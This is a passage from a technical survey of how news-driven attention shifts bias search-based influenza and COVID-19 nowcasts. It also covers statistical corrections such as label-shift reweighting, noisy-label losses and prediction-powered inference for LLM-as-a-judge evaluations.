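3. Treat each term as its own cluster, then repeatedly merge the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with $n_A$ and $n_B$ terms and average curves $c_A$ and $c_B$, the added spread is $\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}\lVert c_A - c_B \rVert^2$.
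4. Inspect the resulting tree of mergers and decide where to cut it. Here it split into three clusters.
5. Correlate each cluster's average curve with confirmed cases and with news volume, and keep the cluster that follows cases best.

| Cluster | Main peak | Correlation with cases | Correlation with news | Some of its terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second half of 2009 | 0.78 | 0.60 | "flu treatment", "vaccine", "hand sanitizer" |
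| 2 | First half of 2009 | 0.16 | 0.83 | "oseltamivir" |
| 3 | No clear peak | Intermediate | Low | "fever", "cough", "disinfectant" |

Case data enter only at the last step, to choose among three clusters, so a chance match is much less likely than when Google picked 45 queries from 50 million. In a Granger test, news also helped to predict the second cluster in later weeks, but the test showed no such effect for the first.

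These groups would have been hard to guess. "Fever" and "cough", the symptoms that define ILI, are not in the best cluster, and "oseltamivir", a flu drug, is in a different cluster from "flu treatment". Mesquita and colleagues suggest that the media use the drug's name and that patients may not remember it.

"Vaccine" is a more doubtful member of the first cluster. The H1N1 vaccine became available in the United States in October 2009, close to the peak in cases, so searches by healthy people looking for a vaccine would have coincided with that peak by chance. The clusters may not apply elsewhere. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* cites a study of Guangdong from 2008 to 2011 in which "fever" tracked official flu data in all four years and "H1N1" in none.

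### Tests on later flu seasons

To test whether the selection was useful after the pandemic, Mesquita and colleagues fitted models to three flu seasons at a time and predicted the fourth, for seasons between 2014 and 2019. They used linear regression and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. In linear regression, the average $R^2$ was 0.81 with the first cluster alone and 0.71 with all 49 terms. In random forests, it was 0.86 with the first cluster and 0.81 with all terms. Using only the first cluster also made the linear regression results vary less from season to season, with a standard deviation of 0.08 instead of 0.16.

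The results for the other clusters make the explanation less certain. These are the averages from the paper's summary table, which differ slightly from those in its text:

| Terms used | Linear regression, $R^2$ | Random forest, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 (followed cases) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Cluster 2 (followed news) | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Cluster 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| All 49 terms | 0.72 | 0.81 |

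The cluster that followed the news also did slightly better than all the terms together, so some of the gain probably comes from having fewer coefficients to fit, regardless of which terms remain. The first cluster's advantage over the second, 0.07 in linear regression and 0.04 in random forests, is a better estimate of what the pandemic data contributed. That advantage might be larger in a season with a scare, but the test seasons did not include 2012–13.

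The test also could not have detected an overestimate like that of Flu Trends. Before fitting, the researchers rescaled cases and searches in each season to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes any difference in level, so a signal that was twice as high all winter would look the same after rescaling. A live nowcast could not use this rescaling, because nobody knows a season's mean until the season is over.

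### Why selection needs a past surge

In ordinary winters, news coverage and illness rise together, so search terms driven by different causes look alike. Suppose one term gets 10 searches per percentage point of ILI and none from news, while another gets 2 per point of ILI and 8 per unit of news. If each point of ILI always comes with one unit of news, both terms get 10 searches per point, and no amount of such data can separate them. But in a week with 1 percent ILI and five units of news, the first gets 10 searches and the second gets 42.

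In *Estimating influenza incidence using search query deceptiveness and generalized ridge regression*, Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues (2019) estimated influenza-like illness (ILI) from real searches such as "flu contagious" and "how long are you contagious", fitting their models over three seasons from 2011 to 2014. The models fit those seasons well but severely overestimated the next two peaks. In the paper's simulations, some terms responded to the media only after the fitting period, and comparison with past reference data cannot identify such terms.

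Their alternative was to use a term's meaning. They took the Wikipedia article on influenza and the 572 articles it links to, turned the titles into search terms, and measured how far apart each article and "Influenza" were in Wikipedia's tree of categories. From this distance they gave each term a risk score $g_k$, from 0.05 for the closest to 0.95 for the farthest. One version of their regression then minimizes

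$$\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_k g_k^2\,\beta_k^2$$

where $y_t$ is ILI, $\hat{y}_t$ is the estimate and $\beta_k$ is the coefficient of term $k$. Distant terms therefore pay a larger penalty. With three seasons of data and the $\lambda$ they used, a term on its own would keep over 99 percent of its coefficient at the closest distance and about 53 percent at the farthest.

This reduced the error on real searches only slightly, and the estimates got no better at showing whether flu was rising or falling. Closeness in meaning can protect against coincidences such as "high school basketball". It is unlikely to help much with attention shifts, because the terms whose searches flu news affects most, such as "swine flu", are also among the closest in meaning to influenza.

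### COVID-19 in Spain

Mesquita and colleagues repeated their analysis with 63 Spanish search terms for COVID-19 and found less distinct boundaries between clusters, which they attribute partly to a shorter period and fewer searches. The first cluster had a correlation of 0.71 with cases and 0.52 with news, and the second had a correlation of 0.13 with cases and 0.71 with news. Granger tests gave no evidence that news came before either cluster.

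They then fitted models to the first wave, from February to June 2020, and predicted the second, from June to November. The first cluster reached an $R^2$ of 0.96 in linear regression and 0.84 in random forests, compared with 0.46 and 0.35 for all the terms. These gains look much larger than those for flu, but they are weaker evidence because the clusters came from data up to September 2020, so the choice of terms already reflected much of the second wave. The linear model with all the terms also had to fit 63 coefficients to about 20 weeks of data, so it would probably have done badly even without news.

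### When news changes what a term means

A search term may stop tracking illness when people learn something new about the symptom it describes. Before mid-March 2020, few people knew that COVID-19 could cause loss of smell, so someone who searched for that symptom probably had it. On March 16, a German newspaper published an interview with the virologist Hendrik Streeck about the symptom, and media around the world repeated the story.

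Sousa-Pinto, Anto and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Impact of Media Coverage on COVID-19–Related Google Trends Data*, found that searches for loss of smell began to rise within the same two weeks in 15 of 17 countries, although their epidemics were at different stages. Until March 15, daily searches for loss of smell or taste had a correlation of 0.80 with new cases in Italy, where there were many infections, but almost no correlation in Germany or the United States. The terms were useful only where enough people were ill, and publicity then led healthy people everywhere to search for them too.

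Asseo, Fierro and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking COVID-19 using taste and smell loss Google searches*, followed the same symptoms until late August. In the week of March 11, smell searches correlated with new cases across Italian regions at 0.97. National correlations over time later declined in Italy and fluctuated widely in the United States, where the searches missed the summer surge. An analyst who chose "loss of smell" in March because it fit so well would have been misled within months.

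The damage may not have been permanent. Toomre, Kandula and Shaman (2023) report in *Longitudinal Association of COVID-19 Hospitalization and Death with Online Search* that, over several years, searches for loss of smell or taste were robustly associated with later hospitalizations and deaths. This may be because curiosity faded once the symptom was widely known, leaving a larger share of searches from people who had it. The studies also used different reference measures, and case counts depend on how many people get tested.

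## 2020–2026: When the reference measure or the signal itself changes

Recalibration assumes that the reference measure keeps its meaning. Suppose that $I$ infections lead to $R = cI$ doctor visits and $S = bI$ searches. Refitting then finds

$$R = \frac{c}{b}\,S$$

The fitted slope halves if half the patients stop going to the doctor ($c$ halves) or if people start searching twice as much ($b$ doubles), and only another source of data can show which happened. The refitted nowcast estimates visits correctly either way, but in the first case anyone who reads it as a measure of infection will see half as much illness as before.

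### Five Dutch systems in 2009

*Comparison of five influenza surveillance systems during the 2009 pandemic* (de Lange, Meijer and colleagues, 2013) compares the systems used in the Netherlands with weekly counts of news reports. The table gives rank correlations.

| System | With visits to family doctors | With newspaper articles, April 20 to January 3 | With newspaper articles, August 31 to January 3 |
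|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to family doctors for influenza-like illness (ILI) | – | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Hospital admissions with confirmed H1N1 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Weekly online survey of about 20,000 volunteers | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Laboratory detections of influenza | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Newspaper coverage peaked five times between April and November, but visits to family doctors peaked only in November. Dutch patients apparently did not rush to the doctor in late April as American patients did. In the autumn, news and illness rose together, and the correlation between them was about as high in the same week as with a one-week lag. De Lange and colleagues therefore found no sign that news came first. However, weekly data would hide a reaction that took only a few days, like the one to the Strep A announcements in England.

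Only laboratory detections peaked in summer, around August 1. De Lange and colleagues attribute this peak to returning travelers and a policy of actively looking for cases, which ended on August 9. The national health institute published the detections every Friday, so the summer news coverage probably followed the testing.

The online survey had the weakest link with the news, which makes sense because volunteers answered the same questions every week and did not have to decide whether to search or see a doctor. But the data cover only 37 weeks, so some of the difference could be chance. Nearly all the volunteers were also aged 15 to 64.

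### COVID-19 and the move to hospital admissions

During the earlier flu pandemic, half of Dutch patients' contacts with their doctors about flu were by telephone, compared with 23 percent at the previous winter's peak. COVID-19 changed how people sought care much more. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection*, point out that telemedicine reduced in-person visits, that case counts often rose and fell with the supply of tests, and that many people never reported home test results.

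COVID-19 also adds to the ILI count. In the week ending October 4, 2025, ILI was 1.6 percent, but clinical laboratories found influenza in only 0.4 percent of the specimens they tested, according to CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2025). Refitting a nowcast to ILI in such weeks makes it track other viruses.

In 2021, FluSight, the CDC's annual forecasting challenge, changed its target from ILI to hospital admissions for influenza (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025, *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*). Hospitals count only patients who test positive, and worry alone rarely gets anyone admitted. Admissions are therefore a better guide to severe influenza, although they still depend on how many patients hospitals test.

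The change left forecasters with much less historical data. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) used about three years of weekly admissions, compared with up to 20 years of ILI. Large models often did best at forecasting ILI, but a small neural network did best among models that used admissions alone. Adding ILI as an input improved admissions forecasts, particularly three to four weeks ahead, so the old reference measure is still useful as a signal.

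The admissions series also has gaps. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) omits data from April 27 to October 31, 2024, because reporting was not mandatory then. In both that report and CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of April 8, 2026* (2026), fewer than 80 percent of US hospitals had submitted complete data for the latest week. The December forecast combined the work of 30 groups and gave a range of 5,400 to 26,800 admissions for the week ending December 27.

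### The 2025 shutdown

The CDC's last weekly flu report before the government shutdown covered the week ending September 20, 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Experts concerned about limited disease surveillance heading into virus season*. The next national update came on November 14. According to a CDC notice from that day, reproduced in FluTrackers' *US FluView weekly surveillance flu report 2025 2026 season for trend analysis* (2025), wastewater data had last been updated on September 25 and would return on November 21.

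States kept collecting data. Georgia had to pause its flu report because it lacked CDC figures, but still had its own data on emergency room visits, according to The Sick Times' *Shutdown leaves gaps in states health data possibly endangering lives* (2025). Rivers, in *CDC data interrupted, so we went state by state*, pieced together national trends from the websites of all 50 state health departments. PopHIVE's *What's the latest in respiratory virus trends?* (2025) used electronic health records, Google searches and data from Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi forecasting group. These sources could show whether illness was rising, but nobody could recalibrate against national ILI until November.

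The CDC later published most of the figures for the missing weeks, so modelers could refit to them. They can't do that for the six months of hospital data missing from 2024. Flu activity was also low throughout the shutdown, so the episode provides little evidence of how accurate nowcasts would be if reporting stopped during a scare.

### ARGO and COVID-19 deaths

Ma and Yang (2021), in *COVID-19 Forecasts Using Internet Search Information in the United States*, adapted ARGO, the model that combines searches with past official data, to forecast deaths up to four weeks ahead. They warned that news coverage and public concern cause unusual spikes in search data, and they took several precautions:

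1. They ignored searches before April 2020, when people were mostly looking for information. For each of 256 queries, they tested delays of 4 to 35 days and kept the one that best matched deaths from April to June.
2. They used only the 23 queries whose delayed volume had a correlation above 0.5 with deaths in those months.
3. They replaced a value with the average of the previous three days if it was above the query's 99.9th percentile and also more than three standard deviations above the past week's average.
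4. They refitted the model to the last 56 days, whereas the original ARGO used 104 weeks, so unusual data dropped out much sooner.

The third precaution offers little protection. Ma and Yang had less than two years of daily data, so only a query's highest value could exceed the 99.9th percentile. Like Google's spike detectors, the rule would also miss a surge lasting several weeks. The choice of queries is less reliable than it looks. US deaths mostly declined from mid-April to the end of June 2020, and public curiosity was probably fading too, so a query driven by curiosity could have matched the decline in deaths.

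Nationally, the model's error was about 20 percent lower than that of a model without search data. The test began in July 2020, after the first large surge of attention, so it does not show how well the model would have performed in March.

Revisions to the official data were another difficulty. Johns Hopkins University corrected its past death counts as errors came to light, while the *New York Times* left its own unchanged. Ma and Yang used the newspaper's series as input because corrected figures would have given the model information that nobody had at the time.

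### New outbreaks

*Real-time estimation of disease activity in emerging outbreaks using internet search information* tested a simplified ARGO on five new outbreaks, using one past case count and a few obvious search terms. The table gives each model's typical error divided by the average number of cases, assuming official counts arrive with a two-week delay.

| Outbreak | Past cases only | Searches only | ARGO |
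|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow fever, Angola | 2.10 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Zika, Colombia | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.37 |
| Plague, Madagascar | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Cholera, Yemen | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.44 |

Search data helped most in Angola and Colombia. In the Ebola and cholera outbreaks, news coverage and searches both jumped well before cases did, and media hype probably biased the estimates, according to the study. For cholera, the model based on searches alone had a typical error as large as the average case count.

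In Madagascar in 2017, searches for "peste", the French word for plague, spiked in mid-October without a matching spike in cases. According to the study, the first news coverage may have caused this spike. The official report of October 16 showed cases falling sharply, but only because many had not been counted yet. The search-based model correctly showed no such fall. It may have been right partly by luck, since searches made out of curiosity would have raised its estimate just when the official count was too low.

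Across all 12 plague reports, the incomplete official counts were more accurate than the models. For the latest week in each report, the official figure was off by an average of 15 percent and ARGO by 39 percent. ARGO was more accurate for Zika, where it was off by 15 percent and the official figure by 33 percent. Whether an early official count is more reliable than a nowcast therefore depends on how complete the count is.

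### Google's search data deteriorate

The proxy signal can also change without any change in what people search for. To protect users' privacy, Google Trends, Google's public source of search data, shows a zero when a term has too few searches. Djorno and colleagues downloaded data for the same 161 flu-related terms in 52 locations several times in early 2024. On February 11, 64 percent of the values were zeros. Two weeks later the share was 84 percent, and by April 21 it was 87 percent.

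Google also announced changes to its data collection in 2011, 2016 and 2022. The 2022 change raised reported volumes, so figures from before and after January 2022 are not comparable. A model refitted on a two-year window would have mixed the two kinds of data until early 2024. In 2019 Google closed Google Correlate, which had supplied many of ARGO's search terms.

Djorno and colleagues repair the data in three steps, starting with clustering. They drop terms with more than 99 percent zeros, keep those with at most 30 percent unchanged, and group the rest by how closely their volumes rise and fall together. They then request the combined volume of each group from Google. In Tennessee, "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had 96, 63 and 86 percent zeros. Adding up the three downloaded series left 60 percent zeros, but a combined request left 40 percent because Google applied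 its privacy threshold to the total.

The second step is smoothing, which reduces the noise that arises because Google reports on a random sample of searches. For a series $x_t$, they find the smooth curve $f$ that minimizes

$$\sum_t (x_t - f_t)^2 + \lambda \int (f''_t)^2\,dt$$

The first term keeps the curve close to the data, and the second penalizes sharp bends. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother curve but can flatten real peaks.

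Smoothing must use only past data, or a test will make the model look better than it could be in practice. Suppose weekly searches are 10, 10, 10 and then 40 as an outbreak begins. A three-week average centered on week 3 rises to 20 a week before the outbreak, but a forecaster could not have calculated it then because it includes week 4. An average of the latest three weeks stays at 10 in week 3 but reaches only 20 in week 4, so it reacts late. Djorno and colleagues fit the curve to a moving window of past weeks and keep only its last point, which is meant to reduce this delay.

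The third step, detrending, removes slow changes caused by new vocabulary or Google's updates. Djorno and colleagues use a statistical test to check whether a series varies around a constant level, a straight line or a curve, and they subtract the line or curve if there is one. If the series fits none of these patterns, they use its week-to-week changes. They estimate the trends only from the training period, again to keep out future information.

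They then forecast flu admissions one week ahead from October 2022 to April 2024. The table shows the mean squared error relative to that of the same model without search data, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Search data | National | States |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Clustered | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Clustered and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Clustered, smoothed and detrended | 0.42 | 0.76 |

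Forecasts were less accurate with raw search data than with no search data. Fully processed search data reduced the squared error by 58 percent nationally and 24 percent in the states, which means the typical error fell by about 35 and 13 percent. The national result is much less certain than the state result because it covers only 80 weeks and the two significance tests gave conflicting results (p = 0.37 and p = 0.044).

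The model could use up to 35 search series with 104 weeks of data, and it had no penalty like ARGO's to shrink unhelpful coefficients. Some of the harm from raw data may therefore come from overfitting, and the harm might have been smaller with ARGO. The three steps also don't remove attention shifts. Djorno and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to preserve peaks, including those that news causes, and a rise in public concern that lasts one winter is too short for detrending to remove.

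### Combining 12 data streams

If any one source can fail, a system can combine many so that no single source determines the result. Lyu and colleagues built LRTrend this way to detect the start of COVID-19 waves. It uses 12 daily data streams, including hospital admissions, confirmed cases, doctor visits, three groups of Google searches, and Facebook surveys about symptoms and testing.

For each stream, LRTrend estimates the growth rate over a recent window, often three weeks. It compares this rate with the stream's past to get a p-value $p_i$, the probability of growth at least that fast when no wave is starting. It then converts each p-value to a standard score and combines the $k$ scores with equal weights:

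$$Z_i = \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i), \qquad Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{k} Z_i$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If one group of searches jumps to a score of 4 and the other 11 streams stay at 0, the combined score is $4/\sqrt{12} \approx 1.15$, below the usual 5 percent threshold of 1.64. If all 12 streams rise to 1, the combined score is 3.46, which is strong evidence of a wave.

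Like ARGO2, the formula assumes independent errors, so news coverage can distort its results. A story that raised the scores for all three groups of searches to 3 would give a combined score of 2.6 and set off an alarm, even if every other stream stayed flat. The story might also increase doctor visits and testing. Equal weights protect much better against a fault in one stream than against a scare that affects several.

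Lyu and colleagues tested LRTrend on 152 US hospital regions from January 2021 to June 2022, at a false positive rate of 5 percent. Combining the four weakest streams improved detection by 50 percent on average over the best single stream among them. The gain was 21 percent for the five medium streams and only 2 percent for the three strongest. Using all 12 streams was at most 5 percent worse than using the best combination chosen in hindsight, so a user does not need to know in advance which streams to trust.

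The results for the strongest streams are partly circular, because Lyu and colleagues used later, complete versions of the same three streams to define when waves began. The gains for the weaker streams are better evidence. Doctor visits alone detected waves poorly in much of the West Coast, the Northeast and the Midwest, possibly because of telemedicine. Combining them with the other medium streams removed most of the regional differences.

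## 2017–2026: Reweighting labels and correcting them with a small trusted sample

Most influenza corrections work on weekly totals. Ratings allow finer corrections because each one is a separate record. It pairs a label, such as a thumbs-up, with an input, which is everything else the analyst can observe about the case. An analyst can give some labels more weight than others or have experts check a few of them. Machine-learning researchers developed these methods for models used on data that differ from their training data. News is only one of many causes of such differences.

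### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the label, $p$ a probability in the old period, and $q$ a probability in the new one.

A covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not how labels depend on them, so $q(x) \neq p(x)$ and $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. For example, a website might attract younger users, while users of any given age give the same ratings as before.

A label shift changes how common each label is, but not what cases with that label look like, so $q(y) \neq p(y)$ but $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but its symptoms stay the same. A cough then becomes a stronger sign of pneumonia, so $p(y \mid x)$ changes too, but only because the label frequencies have changed.

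The relation between input and label can also change, for example when the same people start rating the same answers more generously. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out that if the inputs stay the same, nobody can detect such a change without new labels.

For covariate and label shifts, the correction is a weight. The average of any quantity $g(x,y)$ in the new period is

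$$\sum_{x,y} q(x,y)\,g(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,g(x,y)$$

so old records give the right average for the new period if each has the weight $q(x,y)/p(x,y)$. Under a covariate shift, the unchanged relation cancels:

$$\frac{q(x)\,p(y \mid x)}{p(x)\,p(y \mid x)} = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Under a label shift, $p(x \mid y)$ cancels in the same way and leaves $q(y)/p(y)$. Both weights require that every kind of case in the new data also occurred in the old data. If the relation itself has changed, nothing cancels, and the analyst needs trusted labels from the new period to calculate the weight.

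### A surge of new users

Suppose new users are 10 percent of a website's raters in normal weeks and 60 percent during a surge of publicity. New users approve of 80 percent of what they rate, and regular users 50 percent. The raw approval rate rises from 53 to 68 percent, although neither group has changed its behavior.

To estimate what the usual mix of raters would have said, the analyst gives each new user in the surge a weight of 10/60, or 1/6, and each regular user a weight of 90/40, or 2.25. Out of 100 ratings, 48 approvals from new users then count as 8, and 20 approvals from regular users count as 45. The total is 53, the normal rate. Because the weights are so unequal, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 49 equally weighted ratings.

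If the excitement also leads regular users to approve 60 percent of the time instead of 50, the raw rate is 72 percent and the reweighted rate is 62. The correction fails, and the weights don't reveal it because they depend only on the mix of users, which is the same as before. Looking at regular users separately would show that their approval rate had risen, but not whether the cause was excitement or better answers.

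### Estimating a label shift from a classifier's mistakes

The weight for a label shift seems impossible to calculate, because it requires the frequency of each label in data that have no labels. Lipton and colleagues get around this with a classifier trained on old data. Under a label shift, the classifier makes its mistakes at the same rates as before, so its predictions reveal the new frequencies:

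1. Train the classifier on half of the old labeled data.
2. Run it on the other half and record the confusion matrix $C$, in which $C_{ij}$ is the share of all cases with predicted label $i$ and true label $j$.
3. Run it on the new, unlabeled data and record the share $\mu_i$ of cases with each predicted label.
4. Solve $Cw = \mu$. Each $w_j$ is the weight $q(y=j)/p(y=j)$.
5. Retrain the classifier on the old data with these weights, setting any negative ones to zero.

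Step 4 works because the share of each prediction is a sum over the true labels:

$$\mu_i = \sum_j p(\hat{y}=i \mid y=j)\,q(y=j) = \sum_j C_{ij}\,\frac{q(y=j)}{p(y=j)}$$

For example, suppose a classifier flags 80 percent of posts by people with flu and 10 percent of other posts. If the share of posts by people with flu is $\pi$, the classifier flags $0.1 + 0.7\pi$ of all posts. When it flags 17 percent, $\pi$ is 10 percent, and when it flags 38 percent, $\pi$ is 40 percent. The method works even if the classifier is inaccurate, as long as it flags the two groups at different rates. But the calculation divides by the difference between those rates, so if they were only 10 percentage points apart, an error of one point in the share of flagged posts would become an error of 10 points in the estimate.

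News coverage can easily violate the label-shift assumption. If flu is in the headlines, healthy people may write about it, and the classifier might flag 30 percent of their posts instead of 10 percent. If people with flu still write 10 percent of all posts, the classifier flags 35 percent of the total. The method then estimates that people with flu write 36 percent of posts, because it counts the extra flagged posts from worried healthy people as evidence of illness.

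Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the assumption by reweighting the old inputs and testing whether they resemble the new ones. This might expose the error if the news has also changed the wording of the posts. The share of flagged posts alone cannot test the assumption, because one equation with one unknown has a solution for almost any share.

Lipton and colleagues experimented on handwritten digits and small photographs and simulated the shift by changing how often each class appeared, so the assumption held by design. They warn that correcting for a shift that has not happened can damage a classifier, and they recommend testing for one first. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) adds a test that can confirm a proposed correction without fixing the sample size in advance, but it still recommends methods like that of Lipton and colleagues for measuring the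 shift.

### Correcting for known errors in labels

Weighting a label changes how much it counts but does not correct it if it is wrong. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) correct for wrong labels using a matrix $T$, in which $T_{ij}$ is the probability that a case with true label $i$ receives label $j$. They build $T$ into the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

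Suppose that raters give a thumbs-up to 90 percent of good answers and 30 percent of bad ones. If a model gives an answer a 50 percent chance of being good, the forward correction converts this into a 60 percent chance of a thumbs-up (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) and compares that figure with the actual click. In general, for an observed label $i$, the loss is

$$-\log \sum_j T_{ji}\,\hat{p}(y=j \mid x)$$

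The model can then learn to predict quality, while $T$ accounts for the raters' leniency. The backward correction instead multiplies the losses by the inverse of $T$. In this example, the loss for a thumbs-up becomes 1.17 times the loss for "good" minus 0.17 times the loss for "bad". The loss for a thumbs-down becomes 1.5 times the loss for "bad" minus 0.5 times the loss for "good". The corrected loss, averaged over the raters' errors, equals the loss on the true labels.

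The correction's accuracy depends on how well $T$ is known. In one test, Patrini and colleagues relabeled 60 percent of the images of certain handwritten digits as a similar digit, such as a 2 as a 7. Accuracy was 53.0 percent without correction and 97.3 percent with the forward correction and the true $T$, but 64.9 percent when they estimated $T$ from the noisy data. To estimate $T$, they assumed that the images a network assigned most confidently to each class truly belonged to it, then took the error rates from the network's probabilities for those images.

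On a million clothing photographs with naturally noisy labels, forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.8 percent, even though 50,000 images with both noisy and clean labels were available for estimating $T$. Training on those 50,000 clean labels alone gave 75.2 percent, and adding them after forward correction gave 80.4. The clean labels therefore improved accuracy much more when used for training than when used to estimate error rates.

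A surge in attention would also make an old $T$ out of date. The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true label, so it cannot represent raters who are too generous only when rating answers about a subject in the news.

### Learning the weights from clean examples

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, dispense with both error rates and a theory of what has changed. They use a small set of clean examples to decide, at every step of training, how much each noisy example should count. A gradient is the direction in which an example would move the model's parameters. The weight of example $i$ is proportional to

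$$\max\!\left(0,\ \nabla f_{\text{clean}} \cdot \nabla f_i\right)$$

where $\nabla f_i$ is the gradient of its loss and $\nabla f_{\text{clean}}$ is the average gradient of the clean examples. A noisy example therefore counts if learning from it would also reduce the error on the clean set, and gets a weight of zero if it would increase that error. Training takes about three times as long.

In the headline result, learned weights did only slightly better than random ones. With 40 percent of the labels in a set of small photographs changed at random, accuracy was 68.0 percent without weights, 86.1 percent with random weights and no clean images, and 86.9 percent with learned weights and 1,000 clean images. Ren and colleagues suspect that random weights keep the network from memorizing wrong labels.

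A second test more closely resembles an attention shift because all the label errors went toward a single "background" class. Learned weights, using 10 clean images per class, reached 86.7 percent accuracy, compared with 69.5 percent for random weights. Ordinary training that stopped early and finished on the same clean images reached 85.2 percent, so most of the gain came from having clean labels. With 100 classes, the learned weights had a clearer advantage, 59.3 percent to 55.2. However, if the clean examples date from before a surge in attention, the method may give little weight to valid ratings of new subjects because nothing in the clean set resembles them.

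### Prediction-powered inference

An analyst who needs only an average, such as the share of good answers this week, does not have to repair individual labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average of cheap scores over all the data and correct it with a small random sample that also has trusted labels. With $N$ cases that have only a score $f(\tilde{X}_i)$, and $n$ cases with both a score $f(X_i)$ and a trusted label $Y_i$, the estimate is

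$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)$$

Suppose 68 percent of 10,000 answers pass on a proxy score, and experts judge another 200 answers chosen at random. Of those 200, 140 (70 percent) pass on the proxy score, but the experts approve only 110 (55 percent). The proxy score is therefore 15 percentage points too high in the sample, and subtracting 15 from 68 gives an estimate of 53 percent. This is slightly below the experts' 55 percent because the sample happened to contain a larger share of high-scoring answers than the full set.

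The estimate is valid however poor the scores are. Because the sample is random, its average score is expected to equal the average score of all the answers. The two averages cancel, leaving the average trusted label. The quality of the scores affects only the margin of error, which at 95 percent confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f-Y)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}}$$

If the scores in the example were wrong about only the 30 answers the experts rejected, the margin would be 5.0 points, compared with 6.9 for the expert labels alone. If the scores were coin flips, the margin would still be valid, but at 9.8 points it would be wider than if the scores were ignored. A later version multiplies the scores by a factor $\lambda$ in both parts of the formula. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$,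 and a suitable $\lambda$ guarantees a variance no larger than that of the labels alone.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested how many trusted labels a researcher would need to establish that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. Their method required 189, compared with 449 using labels alone. The reduction was smaller in a study of gene expression, from 900 labels to 764. When they treated the predictions as true, the resulting intervals missed the right answer in every application they tried.

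This protects against any attention shift, provided the sample comes from the same period. If excitement raises every proxy score by 10 points, it adds 10 points to the first term and subtracts 10 from the second, so the analyst does not need to know who was excited or why. But the cases must be chosen at random. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) specifies that whether a case receives a trusted label must not depend on its true label or its proxy score. A company that checks only the answers users complain about violates this condition. The excitement must also not affect the experts, since the method would reproduce any bias in their labels, much as recalibration to doctor visits reproduced the worry of 2009.

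### When the trusted sample is old

Reusing last month's trusted labels saves money, but the formula then subtracts last month's gap from this month's scores. Any change in the gap becomes an error in the estimate. The margin of error does not include this error, because it covers only chance variation in the sample.

The gap can change even if the raters behave exactly as before. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, study AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers. They show that a change in the share of good answers biases the prediction-powered estimate when the trusted sample is old. They recommend inverting the error rates instead, as in the flu example. If $\hat{p}$ is the share that the judge approves, $q_1$ the share of good answers it approves and $q_0$ the share of bad answers it rejects, the estimated share of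 good answers is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This invented example uses the error rates from their simulations, in which the judge approves 90 percent of good answers and 30 percent of bad ones. Half the answers in the old sample were good, but the judge approved 60 percent, so the old gap is −10 points.

| Change since the old sample | Truly good | Judge approves | Corrected with old gap | Corrected with old error rates | Corrected with a fresh sample |
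|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The answers improve | 80% | 78% | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| The judge approves 50% of bad answers | 50% | 70% | 60% | 67% | 50% |

*Averages over many samples, ignoring chance variation.*

When the answers improve, correcting with the old error rates gives the right result, while correcting with the old gap gives a worse estimate than no correction. When the judge becomes more lenient, both corrections fail, and using the old error rates gives the larger error because dividing by 0.6 magnifies the change. A surge of enthusiasm among human raters would have the same effect.

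*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed the advantage of correcting with error rates over its own calibration method under a label shift. About 51 percent of the test cases were positive, while the share in the trusted sample varied from 30 to 70 percent. The error-rate correction was off by less than 0.007 on average, while the calibration method was off by as much as 0.14. However, the error-rate correction had larger standard errors because it divided by only 0.44.

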